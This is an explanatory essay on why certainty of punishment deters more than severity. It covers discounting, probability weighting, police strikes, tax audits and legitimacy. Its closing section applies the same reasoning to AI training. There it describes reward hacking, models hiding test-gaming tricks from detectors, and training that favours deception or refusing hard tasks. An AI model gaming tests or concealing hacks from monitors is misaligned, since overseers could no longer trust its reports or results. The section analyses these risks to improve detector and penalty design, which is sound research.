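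Some economists describe impatience with a hyperbolic curve, which gives an outcome t years away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). The weight falls quickly at first and more slowly later. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (Wang and Pei, 2019) applies this curve to prison sentences. If k is 1, an outcome a year away has half the weight of an immediate one, and a sentence that starts a year late must be twice as long as an immediate one to deter equally. Unlike the simpler β model, this curve also gives less weight to the later years of a sentence. With the same k, doubling an immediate five-year sentence raises its weight by 34%.

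Mastrobuoni and Rivers found that steady discounting fitted the Italian data better than hyperbolic discounting. But their data can't rule out simple present bias, because hardly anyone in it faced a sentence of only a month or two. With longer sentences, a person with a strong present bias and a great dislike of prison would behave just like someone with no present bias and a milder dislike.

Loughran, Paternoster and Weiss (2012), in *Hyperbolic Time Discounting, Offender Time Preferences and Deterrence*, asked 478 students how likely they would be to drive drunk in a hypothetical situation, and varied when the benefits and costs would arrive, from the same night to ten years later. Answers followed a hyperbolic pattern. The researchers report that delaying the benefit by a week raised the stated intention by nearly 10%, and delaying it by a month raised it by only 4%. These increases are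 odd, since a delayed benefit should make the offence less attractive. Delaying the costs had a smaller effect. The patterns didn't depend on how likely the students thought they were to be caught, so the study gives no evidence that impatience changes the effect of certainty.

Delaying a punishment doesn't always weaken its threat. Nagin points out that it always pays to postpone a fine, but that a person may sensibly want to get a prison sentence over with. Someone who dreads a trial for a year suffers during that year too. In theory, more certain punishment can even increase crime. In a model by Leong and Chiba, a person who knows that he will be tempted later avoids crime today to restrain his future self. Present bias and forgetfulness together can then lead him to commit more crimes when the chance of being caught rises.

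### Small chances: ignored or exaggerated

People may also misjudge or distort the chance of punishment. For example, they may treat a very small chance as zero. Suppose a driver ignores any risk below 5%, and the chance of a $1,000 fine is 4%. Raising the fine to $2,000 has no effect, because he still ignores the risk. Doubling the chance to 8% makes him consider the fine, which then has an expected value of $80.

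This favours certainty only when the chance of being caught rises past the threshold at which the driver notices the risk. Below that threshold, raising the chance from 1% to 2% achieves as little as raising the fine, and above it both work. The Pathways interviews with young offenders gave some evidence of such a threshold, but not enough to establish that it exists.

Many experiments suggest that people more often exaggerate small chances. A person who knows that the chance of an event is 1% may act as if it were much higher. The economist Drazen Prelec described this with a weighting function,

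w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α),

where α is between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the person distorts the chance. The β here sets the overall level of the weights and has nothing to do with present bias. If both α and β equal 1, the person uses the true chance. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, illustrate the function with α = 0.5 and β = 1, which gives the following weights.

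| Chance of punishment | Weight | Chance doubled | New weight | Increase in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.7% | 2% | 13.8% | 18% |
| 10% | 21.9% | 20% | 28.1% | 28% |
| 40% | 38.4% | 80% | 62.4% | 62% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 130% |

Doubling a fine doubles the loss, at least for someone to whom each dollar matters equally. But a person who already acts as if a 1% chance of being fined were 12% will less than double that weight when the chance rises to 2%. In the first three rows, doubling the fine therefore deters more than doubling the chance.

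The elasticity of the weight with respect to the chance is αβ(−ln p)^(α−1). For the values in the table, it reaches 1 when the chance is about 78%, and certainty matters more than severity only above that point. With β at 1, this point is at least 69% for any value of α. Few crimes carry such a high chance of punishment, so exaggerating small chances predicts the opposite of what field studies usually report.

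Durlauf and Nagin use the same curve to argue that certainty should work well when the chance is low, and suggest this is one reason hot-spot policing has succeeded. The two conclusions are consistent because they rest on different measures of change. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% adds 2.1 points to the weight, four times as much as raising it from 40% to 41%. One extra percentage point therefore has more effect where the chance is low, but a 10% increase does not. Elasticities compare percentage changes, so on that measure the curve favours severity.

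### Heavy, unlikely penalties under prospect theory

Becker's case for rare and severe punishment assumed that people weigh chances correctly. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, drops that assumption. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and exaggerate small chances. They also become less sensitive as losses grow, so losing $2,000 feels less than twice as bad as losing $1,000.

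The last feature should make people take risks to avoid a loss. *Crime and punishment in times of pandemics* applies this to people who feel that a pandemic has put them behind. If it makes them seek risk, a very high fine with a very low probability is no longer the best policy. But exaggerating small chances has the opposite effect, and this effect is the stronger of the two when the chances are very small. The table uses Tversky and Kahneman's estimate that a loss of x feels like x^0.88, together with Prelec's weights. The last two columns use an arbitrary scale, where higher means more frightening.

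| Chance | Fine | Expected sanction | Threat if people weigh chances correctly | Threat if they exaggerate small chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $100 | 44 | 96 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $100 | 33 | 387 |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $100 | 25 | 1,814 |

Dhami and al-Nowaihi prove that if there is no limit to how bad a punishment can be, then under prospect theory a severe enough punishment deters a crime at any nonzero chance of being punished. The same holds for a related theory that departs from expected utility theory only in how people weigh probabilities.

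Dhami and al-Nowaihi's result makes the weak response to severe penalties harder to explain. They quote Steven Levitt's argument that executions are too rare and too slow for a rational criminal to fear them, and reply that this may be true in practice but contradicts expected utility theory. Levitt's conclusion would follow if criminals treated tiny chances as zero, or if they discounted an execution many years away. The proof includes neither possibility, and it doesn't address the objections about offenders' limited wealth and the punishment of innocent people.

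### Probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term probability neglect for a stronger effect. He argues that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on how good or bad it is and pay little attention to how likely it is. Someone terrified of a plane crash may worry as much about a one-in-ten-million chance as about a one-in-a-million chance.

How a person responds to punishment depends on which outcome he has in mind. If he is picturing ten years in a cell, a longer sentence frightens him more, but an extra patrol does not. If he is picturing the money, neither has much effect. A police officer at the door may then deter him by making him picture being caught. This would look like an effect of certainty, even though he never estimated the odds.

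Probability neglect can predict either result, so it explains little unless researchers establish beforehand what offenders are thinking about. The idea that offenders completely ignore the chance of punishment also conflicts with the evidence, since Danish offenders committed fewer crimes once the police had their DNA. People seem to weigh chances even when the outcome is frightening. Durlauf and Nagin describe an experiment with electric shocks in which participants distorted the chances in the usual way, exaggerating small ones, but still responded to them.

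The same person may both discount the future and misweigh probabilities, but in a survey of 207 people, Wang and Pei found that the strength of one tendency was unrelated to the other. If that is also true of offenders, some may ignore long sentences because they are impatient, while others fear them because they give too much weight to a small risk, and a single average elasticity would hide both effects.

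### The cost of being caught

An arrested person may lose a job, a marriage or the trust of neighbours before any court passes sentence. Nagin thinks that these losses may far exceed the legal penalty, and that they depend more on being caught than on the sentence. Criminologists call the resulting deterrent the fear of arrest.

If A is this fixed cost and S the cost of the sentence, the expected punishment is p(A + S). Doubling p doubles the expected punishment, while doubling the sentence raises it by only S/(A + S). An accountant arrested for theft might lose $80,000 in earnings and reputation, and find the sentence as bad as losing another $20,000. Doubling the sentence would then raise the expected punishment by 20%. For someone with no job and a long record, A might be only $2,000, and doubling the same sentence would raise the expected punishment by 91%.

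The fixed cost therefore implies a large gap for people with much to lose and a small one for everyone else. Trials of mandatory arrest for domestic violence provide some support. The first, in Minneapolis, found in 1984 that arrest reduced reoffending. Repeat trials found a deterrent effect in two cities and none in three others. Durlauf and Nagin report that arrest seemed to deter men of higher social status and to make those of lower status more violent. But these results concern men who had already been arrested, and men might react differently to the threat of arrest.

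Fixed costs such as stigma do not easily explain the behaviour of experienced offenders, who commit a large share of crime. In a 2006 study of felony defendants in large American cities, 76% had been arrested before and half had at least five earlier arrest charges. A sixth arrest probably adds little to the stigma of the first five. Stigma may even encourage crime once a person has a record, because it closes off lawful work. The extra police in London may have deterred respectable people from a first offence through fear of arrest, but they more likely affected career burglars by guarding targets or raising the chance of prison.

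Legal consequences matter as well as stigma. Nagin describes a randomised trial by David Weisburd and colleagues of ways to collect overdue court fines. The imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". These people already had a court judgment against them, so they probably had little stigma left to fear. The trial shows that a likely and imminent jail term can work even if it is short, but it didn't test whether a longer one would have worked better.

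### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations make different predictions for different kinds of punishment, so the evidence can rule some of them out. The table shows whether each one, taken alone, predicts that certainty deters more than severity.

| Explanation | Immediate fine that nobody else hears about | A few days in jail | Long prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady discounting | No | Hardly | Yes |
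| Present bias | No | No | No |
| Ignoring small chances | Only near the threshold | Only near the threshold | Only near the threshold |
| Exaggerating small chances | No, unless the chance is very high | No, unless the chance is very high | No, unless the chance is very high |
| Liking risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed cost of being caught | No | Yes | Only if the cost is large |

Laboratory experiments usually test the first column, where severity usually has a larger effect than certainty. That counts against a general liking for risk, at least among students. Engel and Nagin found that people who like risk responded more to certainty than to severity only when the crime lost money on average. The results fit both ordinary risk aversion and a tendency to exaggerate small chances. In Friesen's low-probability rounds, however, the chance of inspection mattered more than the fine, which is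 the opposite of what we would expect from people who exaggerate small chances.

The limited evidence on short jail terms comes mainly from the one HOPE judge whose longer jail terms did not reduce violations. Discounting can't explain this result, because at any plausible discount rate six weeks in jail weigh almost six times as much as one week. A fixed harm from being caught could explain it, since going to jail for any length of time may threaten a person's job.

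For long sentences, discounting is the best-supported explanation. In the Italian data, the effect of an extra month shrinks as the sentence grows, and the same discount factor comes close to predicting the Californian result. The data can't distinguish impatience from the possibility that the first year in prison is worse than later ones. Mastrobuoni and Rivers argue that the distinction may not matter to a government choosing sentence lengths, because extra years deter little in either case.

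Part of the gap may need no psychological explanation, because police also remove opportunities for crime, which longer sentences can't do.

The explanation matters for police tactics. If certainty outweighs severity mainly because offenders discount the future, a court can shorten long sentences and lose little deterrence, whatever the police do. If the main reason is the stigma of arrest, very frequent arrests for minor offences could weaken the deterrent, because an arrest record probably shames people less where many of their neighbours have one.

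## How much compliance sanctions explain

Most people never rob a shop, and the threat of prison is only one possible reason. Becker's formula combines all the others into a single term, u, which covers everything except the probability and size of punishment. Estimates of how much compliance punishment explains can differ widely for the same people, depending on what researchers measure.

### What a "share" of compliance could mean

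In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 700 would never shoplift, 50 shoplift whatever the risk, and 250 would start if the chance of being caught fell below 10%. Everyone correctly believes that the chance is 20%, so the town has 50 shoplifters.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of potential shoplifters does enforcement deter? | 83% (250 out of 300) |
| How much does shoplifting rise if the chance of being caught falls by a tenth, from 20% to 18%? | Not at all (an elasticity of zero) |
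| How much of the difference between shoplifters and other people do beliefs about the risk explain? | None, because everyone believes the same thing |

Nagin calls the effect of the whole system absolute deterrence and the effect of a small change to it marginal deterrence. He agrees that police, courts and prisons together deter a great deal of crime, but thinks this is of limited use for policy because governments usually choose between small changes. He also warns that a weak response to more punishment doesn't imply a weak response to less. In the town, raising the chance of being caught to 30% would prevent no thefts, but lowering it to 5% would create 250 new shoplifters.

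The answer also depends on whether one counts people or offences. The Norwegian legal scholar Andenaes (1966), in *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment*, imagined a city of a million men who commit 100 rapes a year, and would commit 1,000 if rape were legal. The law in this example prevents nine out of ten rapes, even though about 999,000 of the men would refrain with or without it.

### When the police disappear

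The arrest of the Danish police in September 1944 came closest to removing enforcement altogether. An unarmed watch corps took over, but it could do little unless it caught offenders in the act. Andenaes reports that robberies in Copenhagen rose from ten a month in 1943 to more than a hundred, and that thefts reported to insurance companies rose at least tenfold. Courts punished the few offenders who came before them much more heavily, but this did not make up for the lower chance of being caught.

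The police had probably been preventing less than the roughly 90% of robberies that these figures imply, because some of the later increase would probably have happened anyway. Robberies had already risen from ten a year in 1939 to ten a month in 1943, while the police were still working, and the last years of the war brought blacked-out streets and illegal guns.

Embezzlement and fraud did not rise notably. Andenaes explains that once people discover such a crime, they usually know who committed it. The courts were still operating, so a cashier who stole from his employer in 1944 faced much the same threat as before. The steady figures for fraud therefore don't show that fraudsters ignore punishment.

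Police strikes are usually shorter and less complete. Nearly half of Liverpool's police stopped work in August 1919, and looters attacked about 400 shops over the following days. Montreal's police and firefighters went on strike on 7 October 1969, and the first bank had been robbed by 11:20 a.m., according to Time magazine. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* puts the damage at about $2 million in 16 hours. But the rioting began when taxi drivers led a crowd against a limousine company that controlled the airport trade, so a labour dispute explains some of the violence.

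These strikes are a biased sample because people remember them for the disorder. Pfuhl (1983), in *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime*, studied strikes in 11 American cities and found no significant or systematic effect on reported burglary, robbery, larceny or car theft. This may be because cities found substitutes for the striking officers. Pfuhl also relied on police records, and a striking force may record fewer crimes.

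Homicide figures are less vulnerable to this problem, and Brazil has many police strikes to study, although its constitution forbids them. *When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) uses daily death records from 2000 to 2019. States had 45% more homicides than average during strikes by the military police, who patrol the streets, while deaths in car accidents did not rise. Homicides were no higher than usual during strikes by the civil police, who investigate crimes. This suggests that patrols matter more than detectives in the short run, but the result for the civil police comes from simple averages, and the two kinds of strike differed in other ways, such as length.

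Cardoso and Resende (2018), in *Police and Crime*, estimated an increase of only about 16% for Brazilian strikes between 2010 and 2014. Mancha objects that they used monthly figures, although most of these strikes last a few days. A 45% rise that lasts a week adds only about 10% to the month's total.

Some strikes were far deadlier than the average. In February 2017 the military police of Espírito Santo stopped work. World Politics Review's *Brazil's Police Strike Crisis Highlights Security Reform Failures* (2017) reports 143 killings in ten days, and Bachett and Caruso's *Greves policiais* reports that robbery, theft and looting also rose dramatically. Aziani's *What happens when the police go on strike?* (2022) estimates that a strike in Ceará in early 2020 increased homicides by between 110% and 250%. Police presence fell by roughly half, counting the soldiers sent as replacements. Aziani's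 tentative elasticity of −1.5 to −5.0 is several times larger than most estimates from ordinary changes in police numbers.

Aziani attributes the rise to a lower perceived risk of arrest. But two gangs were fighting over the drug trade in Fortaleza, the state capital, and Mancha found that suspected gang members accounted for about 70% of the increase in homicides in the neighbourhoods the gangs disputed. In his model, both gangs choose to fight because attacking is easier without police and neither can commit to peace. The Ceará estimate is therefore a poor guide to how many people would kill without police in a city with no gang war.

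A police strike is also too short to show what would happen if enforcement ended permanently. It may exaggerate the effect, because looters know the police will soon return and hurry to use the opportunity. It may also understate the effect, because, as Andenaes suggested, only a few people might give in to temptation at first, and others would follow as they saw crimes go unpunished. Robberies in Copenhagen kept rising during the months without police, which fits his idea, but the worsening war could also explain the rise. The reports don't show whether established criminals or new ones committed the extra crimes.

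### Why people pay their taxes

Tax evasion is better suited to measuring small changes in enforcement, because tax authorities can vary the chance of an audit and then see what people report. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's approach to tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer chooses how much income to declare so as to maximise

(1 − p)U(W − θX) + pU(W − θX − π(W − X))

where

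- W is the taxpayer's true income and X is the income declared;
- θ is the tax rate;
- p is the chance of an audit, which always uncovers the truth;
- π is the rate the taxpayer pays on undeclared income after an audit, including the tax itself.

Hiding the first dollar pays if pπ is less than θ. Suppose the tax rate θ is 30% and the penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, so π, the tax plus the penalty, is 36%. A person who hides a dollar saves 30 cents in tax but pays 36 cents if audited. This is profitable on average if p, the chance of an audit, is below 83%. Below that chance, even a risk-averse person should hide at least a little, because risk aversion hardly matters when the stakes are tiny.

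Polinsky and Shavell cite American figures from the 1990s that put the chance of an audit at 1.7%. Someone who earns $50,000 and declares all of it keeps $35,000. If he declares nothing, he keeps $50,000 without an audit and $32,000 with one. For a risk-averse person whose utility is the square root of money, this gamble is worth as much as a certain $49,660, so he does best to declare nothing. Economists often measure risk aversion with a coefficient, which is 0.5 for this person. It would have to exceed about 12.7 for him to declare any income, and most estimates are in the low single digits.

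Actual tax evasion is far lower than the model predicts. James Alm, Gary McClelland and William Schulze studied this gap in their 1992 paper *Why Do People Pay Taxes?* Their experiments suggested that some people exaggerate the small chance of an audit. Other researchers concluded that most taxpayers are honest for reasons outside the model, such as duty or habit.

A field experiment in Denmark pointed to a simpler reason. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. Auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the authority. Evasion was substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. The overall evasion rate was modest because third parties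 reported most income.

A worker whose employer has already reported his wages can't hide them without creating a mismatch between his tax return and the employer's report. His chance of detection is close to 100%, whatever the audit rate, so the Allingham–Sandmo model predicts that he will be honest. The model's prediction of mass evasion came largely from using the audit rate as everyone's chance of detection. High tax compliance is therefore weak evidence of high moral standards. For wages, it is fairly clear that people comply mostly because they are unable to cheat.

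Duty or some other motive still seems to matter for the compliance that sanctions don't explain. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1% of wages and about 55% of income subject to little or no outside reporting. The economic model predicts a figure closer to 100% for the second kind of income, although some taxpayers may overestimate the risk of being caught, and auditors don't find all misreporting.

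In the second year, Kleven and colleagues sent randomly chosen taxpayers in both halves of the sample a letter that threatened an audit. Both the letters and the previous year's audits raised self-reported income, but neither affected income reported by third parties. The letters changed the chance of being caught without changing the penalty or removing any opportunity to cheat, so they isolate the effect of certainty better than police patrols do. No letter announced a higher penalty, so the experiment can't compare the effects of certainty and severity.

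Similar letters in Minnesota in 1995 had mixed results. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian found that when the state warned taxpayers that it would examine their returns closely, those on low and middle incomes reported more income, but those on high incomes reported less. They suggest that wealthy taxpayers, who often have advisers, treated the return as an opening bid in a negotiation. Other letters appealed to conscience or told people that most taxpayers comply. These had little or no effect, but one letter is a weak test of attitudes that people may have held for decades.

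Slightly more or fewer audits would hardly change the wages employees declare on their taxes, because employers also report those wages and detection is already almost certain. If employers stopped reporting, evasion would probably rise a great deal.

### How well beliefs about punishment predict offending

Researchers can also measure how much of the variation in offending goes with differences in perceived risk. Tyler cites a 1993 study of drug laws by Robert MacCoun, in which people's estimates of the risk explained about 5% of the variance in drug use. The correlations between perceived severity and later offending in Paternoster and Iovanni's school survey imply a share of about 4%.

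A factor can explain little of the variance in behavior and still have a large effect. Suppose half of a population thinks the risk of punishment is high, and 10% of that half use drugs, compared with 27% of the other half. Belief then explains about 5% of the variance in drug use. But if the belief causes the difference, convincing everybody that the risk is high would cut drug use from 18.5% of the population to 10%, a 46% drop.

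Travis Pratt and colleagues combined the results of 40 studies of this kind in a 2006 meta-analysis. They called the average link between offending and perceived sanctions modest to negligible. It was weaker in studies that also accounted for other influences, such as friends' behaviour and self-control, which often predicted offending better. Part of this weak link may be the experiential effect, in which undetected offending lowers perceived risk. The results are good evidence that differences in perceived risk do little to explain who offends, but they can't measure the deterrent effect of a risk that everyone recognises.

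### Legitimacy

Tyler, the best-known advocate of a rival explanation, argues that people obey the law mainly because they think the authorities are entitled to make rules, a belief he calls legitimacy. He says this belief depends less on whether people win or lose their cases than on how the police and courts treat them. People want a chance to tell their side, consistent and unbiased decisions, respect, and some sign that officials care about them. Someone who feels a duty to obey doesn't need watching, so this kind of compliance takes fewer resources to maintain.

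In the surveys Tyler relies on, legitimacy predicts compliance better than perceived risk does. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep objected in a 2017 review that researchers had not shown the link to be causal. People who rarely break the law may have friendlier encounters with the police, or a strict upbringing may make people both obedient and respectful of authority. The criminologist Justice Tankebe has criticised the survey measure of legitimacy because people may say they feel obliged to obey when they feel powerless, and a survey would record this as legitimacy.

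Such a comparison also concerns differences between people, so crime could still rise sharply without police even if legitimacy explains more of the variance in compliance than sanctions do.

In a trial published in 2022, David Weisburd and colleagues sent extra police to crime hot spots in three American cities and trained some of the officers in fair procedures. Crime was 14% lower where officers had the training than at other hot spots, and residents were less likely to think that the police harassed people. Tyler reports that crime fell and legitimacy rose, but the published results show no significant difference in residents' views of police legitimacy. Fair treatment may well have reduced crime, but the trial doesn't show that it did so by making people feel a duty to obey.

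Tyler also points out that criminal law almost never rewards people for obeying. Employers use both rewards and sanctions. In a study of employees that he published with Steven Blader in 2000, both influenced whether people followed the rules, while rewards mattered more for how well they worked. Weak effects of punishment therefore don't prove that people ignore incentives.

### Habit and disapproval

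Andenaes argued that punishment can influence people who never think about it. Fear and moral teaching may create a habit of obeying, so that breaking the law doesn't occur to a person even where there is no risk. People can also learn a norm by imitation without knowing a law is behind it. If he is right, some of the effect of punishment would last for years after enforcement ended, and surveys of perceived risk would not measure it at all.

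Other people's disapproval is just as hard to separate from punishment. Neighbours often learn about a crime only through an arrest or a trial, and Andenaes therefore considered the legal system the most effective means of mobilising social disapproval. When the police stop making arrests, offenders also have less reason to fear their neighbours' disapproval.

Compliance cannot be divided neatly into a share for each cause, because the effect of one cause can depend on the others. Suppose a village has 10 thefts a year, and would have 30 without police, 40 without the neighbours' disapproval and 200 without either. The police prevent 20 thefts a year if the neighbours disapprove of theft and 160 if they do not.

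### Conformists, deterrable people and incorrigibles

Greg Pogarsky argued in 2002 that researchers should stop averaging over people who respond differently to the threat of punishment. He asked students about drink-driving and divided them into three groups. Acute conformists would not drink and drive even if they were certain to escape punishment. Deterrable people would be more likely to do it if the risk of punishment disappeared. Incorrigibles would do it regardless. In the shoplifting town, the 700 are acute conformists, the 250 are deterrable and the 50 are incorrigible. Perceived punishment mattered mainly to the deterrable students, partly because of how Pogarsky defined the groups.

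The average effect of a sanction therefore depends on the share of the sample that can be deterred. A survey of conscientious students or a study of people with long criminal records may find little deterrence simply because few of its subjects can be deterred.

The same person can be a conformist about murder and deterrable about speeding, so the groups are not fixed types of people. Andenaes thought moral feelings would prevent most incest without any law, but that preventing theft, and even more so tax evasion, requires the threat of punishment. He thought obedience depends mainly on enforcement for parking and currency rules, where violations carry little moral stigma.

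An incorrigible person might also respond to a much higher risk of punishment. Andenaes expected that very few people would break the law with a police officer on every doorstep. He excepted people too agitated to think about the consequences, assassins willing to die for a cause, and people who consider the penalty a reasonable price, like a busy salesman who keeps getting parking tickets.

### When a fine becomes a price

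A penalty can reduce compliance if people treat it as a price. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals increased and settled at about twice the earlier level. The centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but lateness did not return to its earlier level. The four centres without a fine saw no similar increase.

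One explanation is that the fine replaced a norm. Suppose that staying longer at work is worth 15 shekels to a mother, but the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting is as bad as losing 20, so she arrives on time. If the fine makes her see lateness as a service she can buy, the guilt disappears and only the 10-shekel fine remains, so she comes late. Becker's model can describe this only if a change in f also changes u, and he treated the two as separate.

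Gneezy and Rustichini offered a second explanation that involves no change in norms. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late. The centre might have refused to keep the child. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, so the perceived penalty fell. This would also explain why parents continued to arrive late after the fine ended, since they remembered what they had learned. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

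Both explanations concern a small fine, and the mother in the example would be on time again if it were 30 shekels. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, which Gneezy and Rustichini published the same year, found a comparable pattern for rewards. People offered a small payment for a task did worse than people offered nothing, but larger payments improved performance.

The day-care fine is also very different from criminal punishment because it came with no accusation of wrongdoing. Andenaes thought that people learn from criminal punishment that an act is wrong, which strengthens the norm against it. Tyler cites psychological research in which external sanctions weaken people's own motives for behaving well, and newer studies suggesting that this need not happen if the authorities act fairly. Parking fines are probably closer to the day-care fine than prison is. Becker, for example, treated the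 ticket as a price when he left his car on the street to get to the examination on time.

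## How a penalty in training differs from a threatened punishment

The parents in Haifa learned about the fine and then decided whether to come late. Most of the punishments discussed so far also work by changing what people expect to happen to them. Developers of AI systems can penalise misbehaviour too, but they often do so during training, where a penalty can change a system that has no information about the penalty.

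### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts a system's behaviour towards whatever earned a higher numerical reward. For a language model, which is software that generates text and code, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at a task, such as repairing a faulty program. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
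2. A grader, often a set of automatic tests, gives each attempt a reward.
3. The training program slightly changes the model's internal settings, so that attempts like the better-rewarded ones become more likely and the others less likely.
4. The cycle repeats over a large number of tasks.

Tests check only some of what the developer wants, so a model may write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers without repairing anything. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. To discourage it, developers can use a detector, which is any human or automatic check that flags misbehaviour, and subtract a training penalty from the reward of each attempt it flags.

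A legal threat changes a person's expectations. A burglar who hears about extra patrols may stay at home this month and start again when the patrols end. A training penalty changes the model itself, so the model that makes the next attempt is slightly different from the one the detector flagged. The change lasts after the developer switches the detector off, unless later training reverses it. The nearest human equivalent is specific deterrence, but that still requires the punished offender to remember the punishment and fear another.

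Perceived risk therefore matters much less in training. Residents of American counties had little idea how often the police arrested burglars, which weakens any threat that relies on their knowing. The effect of a training penalty depends on how often the detector actually flags misbehaviour, whatever the system would estimate. Trained systems may also react to signs that someone is watching them, but that is separate from how the penalty shaped them.

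### When training favours honest work

Becker's condition compares the expected utility of an offence with that of the lawful alternative. The equivalent for training compares average rewards. Let

- b be the reward for misbehaving;
- c be the reward for honest work;
- p be the detection rate, the share of misbehaving attempts that the detector flags;
- q be the false-alarm rate, the share of honest attempts that it flags;
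- f be the penalty.

Misbehaviour earns b − pf on average and honest work earns c − qf. Training favours honest work if the second is larger, which means

(p − q)f > b − c.

The left side is the extra penalty that misbehaviour brings on average, and the right side is the extra reward. Polinsky and Shavell's formula for courts that make mistakes has the same structure.

Suppose that hacking the tests earns 1, that honest work earns 0.2 on average because most attempts at the hard task fail, and that there are no false alarms. The model can hack visibly, with code that openly looks up the expected answers, and the detector flags 90% of such attempts. It can also hide the same trick in code that looks like a real calculation, which the detector flags only 10% of the time. Hacking earns less than honest work only if the average penalty exceeds 0.8, so the penalty f for a flagged attempt must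 be above 0.89 for the visible hack and above 8 for the hidden one.

| Penalty f | Honest work | Visible hack | Hidden hack | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | Either hack |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.95 | Hidden hack |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Hidden hack |
| 5 | 0.2 | −3.5 | 0.5 | Hidden hack |
| 9 | 0.2 | −7.1 | 0.1 | Honest work |

A penalty between 0.89 and 8 makes the visible hack worse than honest work but leaves the hidden hack better than both, so training pushes the model from the visible hack to the hidden one. The developer may not notice. If 500 of 1,000 attempts are visible hacks, the detector flags 450. If all 500 become hidden hacks, it flags 50, so hacking appears to have fallen by 89% even though the number of hacks is unchanged. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) provides some evidence that detection rates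 matter this much in practice. One training method it tested produced mostly deceptive answers once a lie detector caught less than about 70% of lies.

Because the condition uses average rewards, it treats the system like a risk-neutral offender. If the detector raises no false alarms, doubling the detection rate has the same effect as doubling the penalty. If it does raise them, doubling the detection rate has a larger effect, provided the false alarm rate doesn't rise too. For example, if the detector flags 10% of hidden hacks and 5% of honest attempts, raising the first figure to 20% triples p − q and therefore the left side of the condition, while doubling the penalty only doubles the left side.

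### Detectors that make mistakes

If the detector flags hidden hacks no more often than honest attempts (p ≤ q), no penalty is large enough to make honest work score higher than hacking. For example, if it flags 10% of hidden hacks and 15% of honest attempts, the penalty lowers the average reward for honest work more than for hacking, and a larger penalty increases hacking's advantage.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a related result for GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. The analysis covers the case where the reward is only the detector's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. After rescaling, the average reward for good attempts is (p − q)/σ higher than for bad ones. If half the attempts are bad, a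 detector with p at 90% and q at 10% gives a gap of 1.6. With p at 20% and the same q, the gap is 0.28. When p equals q, the system learns nothing from the reward, and when p is below q, training reinforces the bad attempts.

In that setting, training discourages misbehaviour whenever p is above q, because misbehaviour has no other advantage. In the hacking example, misbehaviour earns an extra 0.8, so p has to exceed q by enough for the penalty to outweigh that gain.

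*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction on real, faulty graders with three families of models. Types of wrong answer spread during training where p − q was negative and died out where it was positive. According to the study, an average of p − q can mislead. If p − q is 0.8 on 90 tasks and −0.2 on ten, the average is 0.7, but training still rewards wrong answers on the ten. Such tasks are hard to find in advance, and attempts made during training exposed 74 faulty tasks that an earlier audit had passed.

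A developer who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a correction that subtracts the pass rate of wrong answers from each reward, then divides by the difference between the pass rates of right and wrong answers. In its experiments, wrong answers passed 10% of the time and right answers failed 20% of the time, so a pass became a reward of 1.29 and a fail became −0.14. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect grader. Models trained this way on mathematics problems did almost as well as models trained with error-free rewards.

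The researchers added those errors themselves, at fixed rates. If training moves a system towards hidden misbehaviour, p falls and the correction uses an outdated value. The correction also works badly with weak detectors. When p − q is 0.05, dividing by it makes every random error in the reward 20 times larger.

### Why developers can't simply raise the penalty

In Becker's model, a high penalty is a cheap way to make up for a low chance of detection, but the penalty is limited by what the offender owns. A training penalty is only a number, so it has no such limit, though large penalties cause other problems.

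False alarms mean that large penalties also reduce the average reward for honest work. If the detector flags 10% of hidden hacks and 5% of honest attempts, the penalty has to exceed 16 to make hacking score worse than honest work, and at that level honest work earns −0.6 on average. A model that declines the task and earns 0 would do better, so training would favour refusing hard tasks. Firms respond to a similar incentive when they exceed a standard because inspectors measure compliance imprecisely.

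Rescaling can also limit the effect of a large penalty. The threshold of 8 in the example assumes that the algorithm uses rewards as they are, but GRPO rescales them within each group. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains four honest ones and four hidden hacks, with no false alarms. There is a 66% chance that the detector misses all four hacks, which then score +1 after rescaling while the honest attempts score −1. If it catches one, even an enormous penalty can't push that attempt's score below about −2.6, and the other seven attempts, including the three undetected hacks, score about +0.4 each. On average, the hacks still score about one point higher than the honest attempts, however large the penalty is. In a group of 64, the detector almost always catches at least one hack, and a large enough penalty does favour honest work.

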